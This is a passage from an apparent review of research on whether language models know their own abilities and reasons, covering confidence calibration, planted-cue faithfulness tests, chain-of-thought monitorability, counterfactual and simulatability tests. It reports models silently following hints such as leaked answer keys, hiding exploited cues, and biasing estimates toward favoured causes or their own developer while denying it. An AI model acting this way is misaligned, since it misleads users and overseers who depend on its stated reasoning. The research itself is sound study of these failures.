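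Other tests found much more overconfidence. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Because its confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer, it was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels.

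A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it, not only on the answer itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, their confidence was close to 0% when the answers appeared as the user's and up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own.

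### Forecasting success on longer tasks

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of settling. The model then gave a probability of success for each. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that were already solved or had flawed statements. On the remaining 87, the model's forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%).

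The Brier score was 0.351, worse than predicting 50% every time, but the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many the model would solve. The ranking may be less reliable than it looks because the model solved only nine problems, several with the same proof strategy. The selection of problems also makes overconfidence more likely, because a model's list of its best prospects will include more of its overestimates than its underestimates.

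Experience of failure can make a model more cautious without making it better at telling which tasks it can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models nine coding jobs in a row, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. A success paid $1 and a failure cost $1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose, but its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separated the jobs it could do from those it couldn't, didn't improve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and made almost nothing. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, so their poor decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

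Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models a set of real software problems and asked them after every step to forecast whether they would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after they finished than after their first step.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate copy of each model forecast the outcome of 100 harder software tasks. Before the work began, the copy could read the code but not run it. Once the work was done, it could also read the proposed solution.

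| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution seemed to make discrimination slightly worse, although no individual difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a plausible solution distracts the model from the task's difficulty. In one case, the copy estimated a 45% chance of success because the coding agent might not get the exact name of a browser setting right. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a tidy solution, which failed.

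The copies became less confident as they followed the work in progress. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But it fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 on tasks that failed, so a falling forecast did not indicate that a task would fail. The Sonnet models in the study by Barkan and colleagues became more confident instead, possibly because they were judging their own unfinished work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues told a separate copy to look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed.

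Training can improve these forecasts, but some of the improvement may come from simple cues. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state, at each step of a task, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. On recorded attempts at simulated household tasks, training raised the AUROC from 0.517 to 0.681. However, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.787. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two cues, the model's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.626.

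During further training on live tasks, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail. It had more difficulty telling successful attempts from failing ones at the same task, which requires information about how each attempt is going, beyond what the agent usually finds hard.

### Whether confidence rests on privileged access

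If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, its confidence should predict its success better than an outsider's does. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then tested them. With such access, if Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't, Claude should be more likely to get it right. But differences in confidence between models barely predicted differences in performance. The average correlation between the two was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions, and it disappeared among models with similar overall accuracy.

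The apparent exception in mathematics, an average correlation of 0.072, came from comparing reasoning models with other models. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Trying the problem first can produce a good forecast, but an outsider could also have the model do this.

Moran and Whiting also asked individual models the same question 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as a forecast. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgments did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly found that Qwen2.5-72B, after training, was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right.

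Such comparisons could miss a real advantage if models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this possibility with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each model's hidden states at the end of a question, before it answered, to predict whether the answer would be right. They trained other probes to predict the same model's success from the hidden states of another model given the same question. This resembles cross-prediction, but uses hidden states instead of written predictions.

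Across all the questions, a model's own states did not consistently predict its success better than another model's states did. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On these questions, a probe that uses Gemma's states to predict whether Gemma will be right also predicts whether Llama will be. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

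On these questions, each model's own states predicted its success better than the other models' states did, for all three models on all three factual datasets. A model's own states had no such advantage in mathematics. The table gives results from a version that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. Each figure is the AUROC from a model's own states minus the best AUROC from another model's states, averaged over layers.

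| Model whose success the probes predict | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

All the TriviaQA and HotpotQA advantages were statistically significant, but on Mintaka only Llama's was. On GSM1K, a second mathematics dataset, other models' states usually predicted a model's correctness better than its own states did in the original three-model test. The advantage on factual questions was absent in early layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it arises because each model retrieves its own stored facts, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends on its structure, which any model can assess.

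The advantage is small, and prediction on these questions was poor. The TriviaQA results imply AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6, even from a model's own states. The test also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. When exactly one model is right, Gemma's success means Llama's failure, so a probe that learned to predict Llama's success from signs of Gemma's will be wrong. The result is still evidence that hidden states contain information specific to each model, but this information made little difference on an ordinary mix of questions.

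A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use when it states its confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models act on such information by letting them answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Many models were more likely to answer a question themselves if they had answered it correctly before, even after controlling for cues such as topic and length. The effect was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3, and the controls didn't include another model's judgment of the same questions.

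*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) provides better evidence that a model's stated confidence can depend on an internal assessment of its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the hidden state of Gemma 3 27B just after its answer and replaced it with one from a low-confidence answer. The model then reported less confidence, although the question and answer hadn't changed. This doesn't show that the assessment is privileged, because another model that read the same question and answer might judge the answer equally well.

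### Knowing that an answer may be wrong and knowing why

Suppose a model's multiplication errors all come from failing to carry a digit. From feedback, it could learn that it is right 95% of the time with three-digit numbers and 60% of the time with six-digit numbers. If it reports these figures as its confidence, it will be well calibrated and will discriminate fairly well between right and wrong answers. It needs only the length of the numbers to do this, so when asked what goes wrong, it might still wrongly answer that it misreads digits.

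Testers can change a model's input and compare its confidence before and after to help find the source of an error. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, and its P(IK), the probability it assigned to knowing the answer, was 18%. When they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, P(IK) rose to 78%. The increase suggests that the model had lacked a fact that the article supplied, which a tester could not have inferred from the 18% alone.

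Asking a model to look for faults can produce a more specific reason for doubt. Kaddour and colleagues describe a software fix that failed, although a reviewing model had given it an 85% chance of being correct. When told to search for bugs, a reviewer found that another part of the program would leave out the new information, and it lowered the estimate to 25%. But across all 100 tasks, the same instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by about 11 points on working solutions and 12 on failing ones. Its ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30 because its estimates were lower overall, but it did not get better at telling good solutions from bad ones.

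## Tests of the reasons models give

Testers can compare a model's forecast of success with the result, but they can't check its reason for an answer the same way because they usually don't know what caused the answer. One solution is to create the cause themselves.

### Planting a cause in the prompt

In a planted-cue test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when the cue is present, the cue probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue. Most of these studies examine the chain of thought rather than an explanation the model gives afterwards.

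Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes one of their experiments, in which they arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for a new question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed reasoning for their wrong answers but, much like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings experiment, never mentioned position.

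In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Models rewarded in training for exploiting such cues used them more often but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

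Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions. The cues always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to match the cue, and in 69.7% of these its reasoning acknowledged the cue. The rate depended heavily on the kind of cue.

| Cue | Answers that switched | Share acknowledging the cue |
|---|---|---|
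| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question includes an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge social pressure, whether from an expert or from their own supposed earlier answer. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little relation to model size.

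DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue 74.8% of the time in this study, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's cues were more explicit, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. The measured rate also depends on the scoring method. In a companion study, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 responses in three ways. With a keyword search, the rate of acknowledgment was 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models to judge the unclear cases raised it to 82.6%, and using Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge gave 69.7%.

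The difference was much larger for the professor's opinion, where the rate was 97.3% with the keyword search and panel and 53.9% with Claude. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, but Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model might write that a professor favors B and that it will work out the answer itself, then arrive at B, which mentions the cue without acknowledging any influence from it. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers counted every mention of the cue or only acknowledgments of its influence.

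Keywords referring to the cue appeared in the models' reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time, so a user who sees only the final answer would miss most acknowledgments of the cue.

### How often a model follows a cue silently

The disclosure rate covers only the cases where a model followed the cue. To find out how often a model follows cues silently, we also need to know how often it follows them at all:

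U = F × (1 − D)

Here F is the share of cues that the model follows, D is the share of those followed cues that it discloses, and U is the share of all cues that it follows without disclosing. Suppose model A follows 80% of cues and discloses half of those, so its U is 40%. Model B follows 10% and discloses a fifth of those, so its U is 8%. Model B has the worse disclosure rate, but it gives users answers with an undisclosed bias much less often.

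Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used this calculation to study 15 open-weight models. The cues indicated a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, in tasks like discussing a county vote on resettling refugees. Some cues were in the user's message, and others came from a tool, as when an AI agent looks up the user's emails. Each cue was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers counted a case as disclosed only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

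All 15 models disclosed less when the cue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference. Failure to recognize the preference probably doesn't explain this, since the 11 models that took a separate test identified it more than 80% of the time.

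How often a model follows a preference and how often it discloses one both matter. OLMo rarely disclosed a preference it got from a tool, but it also rarely followed one, so its rate of silent following was low. The GPT-OSS models also rarely disclosed preferences, but they followed them often.

Telling models to attribute each piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between disclosure of cues from tools and cues in user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mainly because they became worse at disclosing cues in the user's message.

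These figures probably include some answers that the cue didn't cause. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model gave no firm opinion without the cue, but on another attempt without it, the model might have given the preferred opinion by chance.

### What an omission proves

If a cue changed a model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation leaves out a cause, but the reasons it does give may still be true. For example, if a prompt says that a professor favors option B, the model might look harder for evidence for B, find some, and choose B because of it. An explanation that cites only this evidence would omit the professor's opinion but still give a real reason for the choice.

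Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-cue tests wrongly count such incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They tested three small models and found, like earlier researchers, that at least 80% of explanations omitted a cue that had changed the answer. They then replaced the written reasoning in these cases with three dots. If this changed the answer, the reasoning had mattered. In many settings more than 20% of answers changed, and in one 60% did, but in most settings the majority stayed the same. They also found that unmentioned cues could affect the answer partly through the written reasoning, as in the example of the professor.

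Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the cue if it had more chances. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept those that gave the answer suggested by the cue. If there are n such responses and c of them mention the cue, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's opinion as the cue, this figure reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. It hardly rose for cues hidden in data tags or marked with black squares. The researchers conclude that many of the omissions about the professor came from compressing the reasoning into a short text, since the model could mention him in other attempts.

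This measure overstates how often a user would see a model mention the cue. If 10 out of 100 responses mention the professor, faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@16 is 84%. A user normally reads one response, which would omit the professor nine times out of ten. The higher score shows that the model can mention the cue even if one response omits it, but that response is still incomplete.

### When models stop following the cues

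A planted-cue test works only if the cue changes the answer. As models get better at ignoring misleading hints, there are fewer cases to examine, and these may be unusual, such as questions that are especially hard for the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", because its earlier tests relied on misbehavior that it no longer regularly saw.

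A model's written reasoning can still reveal that a cue influenced its answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with simple cues, which give the answer directly, and complex cues, which the model has to work out. Every model followed simple cues without mentioning them more often than it chose the same answers without a cue, although the size of the effect varied about tenfold. With complex cues, the models did this little more often than the baseline, except for Qwen3.5-122B, which exceeded it by 17 percentage points. A likely reason for the difference between simple and complex cues is that a model that needs written steps to decode a cue reveals the cue in those steps.

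The same study found that a model followed complex cues about half as often when the researchers excluded questions that were too hard for it. On those questions, the model may have used the cue because it had no good answer of its own.

Another approach is to look for influences that current models don't resist. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' own values bias answers that are supposed to be neutral. In one task, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet. In some versions, the user will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. In others, a low estimate leads to the good donation. A difference between the estimates in the two sets of versions shows that the donation affected them.

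Most models showed some bias. In one example, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 40 million spots or fewer. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. In a version where a high estimate favored the good cause, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote in its reasoning that it should aim above the threshold to support that cause.

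A disclosure rate can understate the difference between these explanations. Qwen admitted the influence, while Claude mentioned the bet and the threshold but said it was ignoring them. Betley and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations that admit a bias, merely mention a possible bias, don't mention it, or deny it. A denial is worse than an omission because it can't result from simply shortening the account of the model's reasoning.

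In a more realistic task, a user considering an investment asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely mentioned that their estimates were biased. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI.

These results show that a model can pass the older tests by ignoring hints and still give false accounts of what influences it. They aren't enough to conclude that Claude is less honest than GPT in general, since the researchers developed most of the tasks by testing Claude, and a model may show no bias because it has no preference about the outcome.

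### The case that a chain of thought is not an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper by Fazl Barez and colleagues, uses planted-cue tests to support a more general argument. It sets four requirements for a faithful explanation. The steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning rather than something else, and the explanation must include every critical cause. The reasoning should also be sound, but the paper applies this requirement less strictly because a model can truthfully report bad reasoning.

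The paper describes chains of thought that don't meet these requirements even when nobody has planted a cue. For example, a model may calculate one side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then use 13 in the next step without mentioning a correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have done some of the computation outside the text. In another example, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's calculation of the square root of 144. The model still answered 12, so it didn't need the step.

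Barez and colleagues suggest that such failures are partly due to how transformers work. A model can follow several routes to an answer at once, such as recalling it and calculating it, but its text presents a single sequence of steps. If one route is enough, deleting the text that describes another may not change the answer.

They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought methods, to estimate how many rely on chains of thought as explanations. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's real computation. The share was higher among medical papers, at 14 out of 35.

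Zaman and Srivastava disagree with Barez and colleagues about what to conclude when a chain of thought omits one important cause. Zaman and Srivastava emphasize that the remaining steps may still be informative, though they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues don't require a chain of thought to describe every internal computation, but they reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous where people rely on the explanation. Both can be right about the same text. Suppose a medical model's reasoning correctly describes how it used a patient's symptoms but omits the effect of a colleague's guess. A doctor can use the reasoning to check the medical argument, but she can't tell from it whether the model would have reached the same diagnosis without the guess.

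### Reports that change when the task doesn't

Planted-cue tests change the model's behavior and check whether its explanation reflects the change. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) instead keeps the situation the same and checks whether the model's report also stays the same. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With each action, the models rated their distress from 1 to 7.

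The models could also use a tool described as relieving "processing strain" by resetting their internal state. The tool did nothing except return a message that the reset was complete. After they used it, their distress ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. Ratings fell less after they used a neutral tool that checked the system's status. Changing the reset tool's final message to a neutral one made little difference to the average effect, so the tool's description seems to have been the main cause. The effect persisted in two of the four models even when they were instructed to ignore such language and report only on the task.

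The models decided when to use the tool, and its description included an instruction to use it when they noticed strain. Some of the fall may therefore be a return to normal after an unusually high rating. The test also concerns reports about states, not reasons for decisions. Szeider notes that the description might have changed some internal state, which the models then reported correctly. Either way, the ratings don't reliably indicate how the task is going.

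### Asking a model what would change its decision

A tester can also ask a model to explain a decision by describing what would have changed it. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. Its explanation might be that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. This is a self-generated counterfactual, and a tester can check it by submitting the edited case in a new conversation. Andreas Madsen and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2024.

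The edit has to change the decision to be informative, and it should be as small as possible. A model's claim that it would have predicted low risk for a healthy 20-year-old woman may be correct, but a doctor learns little from it about why the model predicted high risk for this man.

Harry Mayne and colleagues tested both requirements in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They used simplified data on incomes, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features per case. In the income data, for instance, seven models judged from a person's age and education whether the person earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran each model on all 1,920 possible combinations, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed.

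They measured how far an edit went beyond the smallest one that would have worked:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the model's edited version, and x* is the closest case to x that the model would have decided differently. The distance d ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between the most different cases in the data. If x* is 0.05 from x and x′ is 0.45 from x, the excess is 0.40.

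When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that changed the decision but changed the inputs much more than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 model changed the decision every time, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases.

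When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change the decision, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of edits that worked fell from an average of 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found a smallest possible edit only 14.9% of the time on average.

The researchers considered several possible reasons for this. To check whether edits failed by chance because the models' decisions vary, they repeated the income task with 50 different wordings for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed every time. An inability to compare distances may have held back weaker models, but o3's counterfactuals were poor even though it always identified the closest of four cases in a separate test.

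In its reasoning on 30 randomly chosen examples from the house-price task, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared possible edits by distance but never tried to predict what it would decide. It often wrote as if some other model, which it couldn't examine, would make the decision. When the researchers gave it a six-step plan that included predicting its own decisions, its success rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. They noticed that its predictions were often wrong.

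When a model explains a decision by saying it would have approved a different case, it is predicting its own behavior, so if the prediction is wrong, the explanation is wrong too. A model can make this mistake and still know which features matter.

The evidence that models don't try to predict their own behavior comes from one model and one dataset, and a model might make such predictions without writing them down. Still, this model's edits were no better than we would expect if it had made no predictions, and telling it to make them barely helped.

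### Scoring explanations by how well they help prediction

In another kind of test, an observer predicts what the model will do, with and without seeing its explanation. If the explanation describes how the model decides, it should make the predictions more accurate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and others, applies this test to 18 models.

The model decides a case and explains its decision. The observer, another language model, sees the case and the decision and predicts what the model will decide in a similar case. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is the rise in its accuracy when it has the explanation.

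An observer who is already right 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 percentage points. The researchers therefore divide the gain by the largest possible improvement:

normalized gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, so the normalized gain is 30%. A normalized gain of 100% means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanations, zero means they don't help, and a negative value means they make predictions worse.

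The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. For most datasets, the researchers paired real cases instead of editing the text, because editing can create unrealistic combinations. They averaged the results over five observer models.

Every model's explanations helped on average. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across models, so the best model's explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. Among the datasets, gains were highest for the diabetes data, at 42.8%, and lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%.

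Some explanations misled the observers. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 6% to 9% for the larger commercial models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. An observer who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again when the researchers swapped the men and women. Instead, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

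Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. The reversal suggests that gender influenced the decisions, but each model answered each version only once, so chance could have contributed. The wider results don't suggest that models mainly misrepresent their use of sensitive characteristics. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.

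Random variation explains only part of the remaining error. The researchers calculated how well an observer would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. This observer's normalized gain would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 35.6% using the explanations. For Gemma-3-27B, it would be 91.0%, compared with 34.9%.

### Whether a helpful explanation is faithful

An explanation can improve predictions without naming the true cause. In the earlier example of a model that decides loans by postcode, the false reason "income" raised an observer's accuracy from 50% to 80%. That is a normalized gain of 60%, higher than any model's average in this study. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares predictions made by people and language models with and without explanations, and treats simulatability as a measure of how useful explanations are.

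Using real cases may make this problem worse. Only cases where the true and false reasons would lead to different decisions can expose the false one. These may be rare in real data when two features often go together, as education and occupation do. Artificial edits can separate the two features, but they may also describe people who are unlikely to exist.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues recognized that any plausible explanation might help an observer, so they compared a model's own explanations with those from other families of models, as described earlier. Each replacement explanation came from a model that had made the same decision.

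| Model family | Normalized gain from its own explanations | Normalized gain from another model's explanations | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every family, which is evidence of privileged access. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though those models were explaining their own decisions. Observers therefore gained mostly information that another model could supply, such as a plausible reason for that decision.

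This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their behavior with shared beliefs about causes, which are sometimes correct. The total gain therefore doesn't show whether a model knows its own reasons or only the usual ones, and the part of the gain that requires the model's own explanations is small.

Even this part may come only from a model's similarity to itself, an objection that Song, Mahowald and Hu raised about self-prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues compared models from different families, not near-identical ones, so their comparison leaves this possibility open.

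*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general objection to tests that alter the input. Such tests assume that a model decides similar cases in similar ways, but removing a comma can change a language model's answer. A model may also rely on its general knowledge and still label a review as positive or negative after every word that expresses an opinion is removed. If its explanation cited those words, the unchanged answer could mean that the explanation was false or that the edit changed how the model decided.

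*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids some of this by using natural cases and estimating how much the answers vary between runs. It is still hard to say what caused a particular answer. A high score shows that explanations tend to help with a certain set of cases, but a doctor reading a single explanation can't tell from the score whether that explanation is misleading.

### How one group found both results

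Mayne was a lead author on both the study of smallest changes and the study of simulatability, and both used data on incomes and heart disease. Their conclusions sound opposed mainly because the two studies gave models different tasks.

Suppose a model says it predicted heart disease because the patient is old. This explanation helps an observer predict the model's decision about a much younger patient, even if neither of them knows the exact age at which the decision changes. To give the smallest change that would alter its decision, the model has to know that age. It also has to find the right case among many possible ones, whereas the observer only has to judge a case that someone else has chosen.

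The scoring also differed, since an edit that stops just short of the boundary fails completely, while an explanation gets credit for any improvement in the observer's predictions. The best models' explanations removed about a third of the errors. This is compatible with models being able to identify roughly which features matter but being poor at predicting where their decisions change. The second study also used newer models, which may account for some of the difference in results.

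Noah Siegel likewise co-authored two papers that sound opposed, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. These are also compatible, because explanations can contain useful information on average and still omit causes too often for anyone to rely on them without checking.

The positive study tested whether explanations help observers predict a model, not whether the model can predict itself. But a preliminary analysis in the study compared the quality of explanations with the models' stated confidence in their answers, which is a kind of self-prediction. Explanations helped observers more when the model was more confident. Self-explanation and self-prediction might be linked, but easy cases could produce the same pattern. If one feature clearly decides a case, a model has good reason to be confident, and the obvious explanation is likely to be right.

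## Models trained on a rule or preference that the experimenter knows

A model that mentions a cue planted in its prompt may do so only because the cue looks relevant. Researchers can avoid this problem by fine-tuning the model to follow a rule instead of planting a cue. For example, they could fine-tune a model on thousands of lending decisions that favor certain postcodes, without ever stating the rule, and then ask it in a new conversation which postcodes it favors. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, and if the researchers picked the postcodes at random, the model can't infer it from general knowledge of lending.

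Researchers can score a model's report of its rule or preference because they know what they trained the model to do. But training sometimes produces a rule that only resembles the intended one, so they also need to test how the model behaves after training. A report is accurate if it matches this behavior, even where the behavior departs from the training data.

### Rules that GPT-3 followed but couldn't state

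In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built an early test of this kind called ArticulateRules. They did most of the work by mid-2023, so the results are for old models. A model labels strings of five words "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". In a separate task, it has to state the rule.

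GPT-3 couldn't apply most of the rules reliably from examples alone, so the researchers fine-tuned it on labeled strings. These included strings altered to help identify the rule. For example, replacing "cat" with "gato" tests whether the model responds to the English word or its meaning. After this training, GPT-3 applied ten types of rule with more than 90% accuracy on both ordinary and altered strings. But when the researchers asked it to state the rule in its own words, it failed in all 200 cases.

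They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on correct explanations of nine types of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each type. For seven of the ten types, it still never stated the rule correctly, and its accuracy exceeded 15% for only one type. It did better when it only had to choose between two possible rules, scoring above chance on nine of the ten types after training.

GPT-3 may have failed partly because it wasn't following the simple rules exactly. When the researchers left Markdown alterations out of the training, GPT-3's accuracy on strings altered that way was above 90% for only three of the ten types of rule. If it was using a messier rule, a sentence stating the simple rule didn't fully describe what it did. GPT-3 also had little variety to learn from, since it had to explain a tenth type of rule after learning to explain only nine.

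GPT-4 did much better without any fine-tuning. On the three types of rule that each model applied best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) also reports that GPT-4 very consistently describes the rules it seems to use to classify objects.

However, the prompts in ArticulateRules contained dozens of labeled examples, and Sherburn and colleagues found that a person could work out even the hardest rule from 16 examples. GPT-4 could have done the same without knowing anything about how it had labeled the strings, and they acknowledge that their test can't rule this out. To rule it out, an experimenter has to remove the examples from the prompt.

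### Tendencies that nobody described to the model

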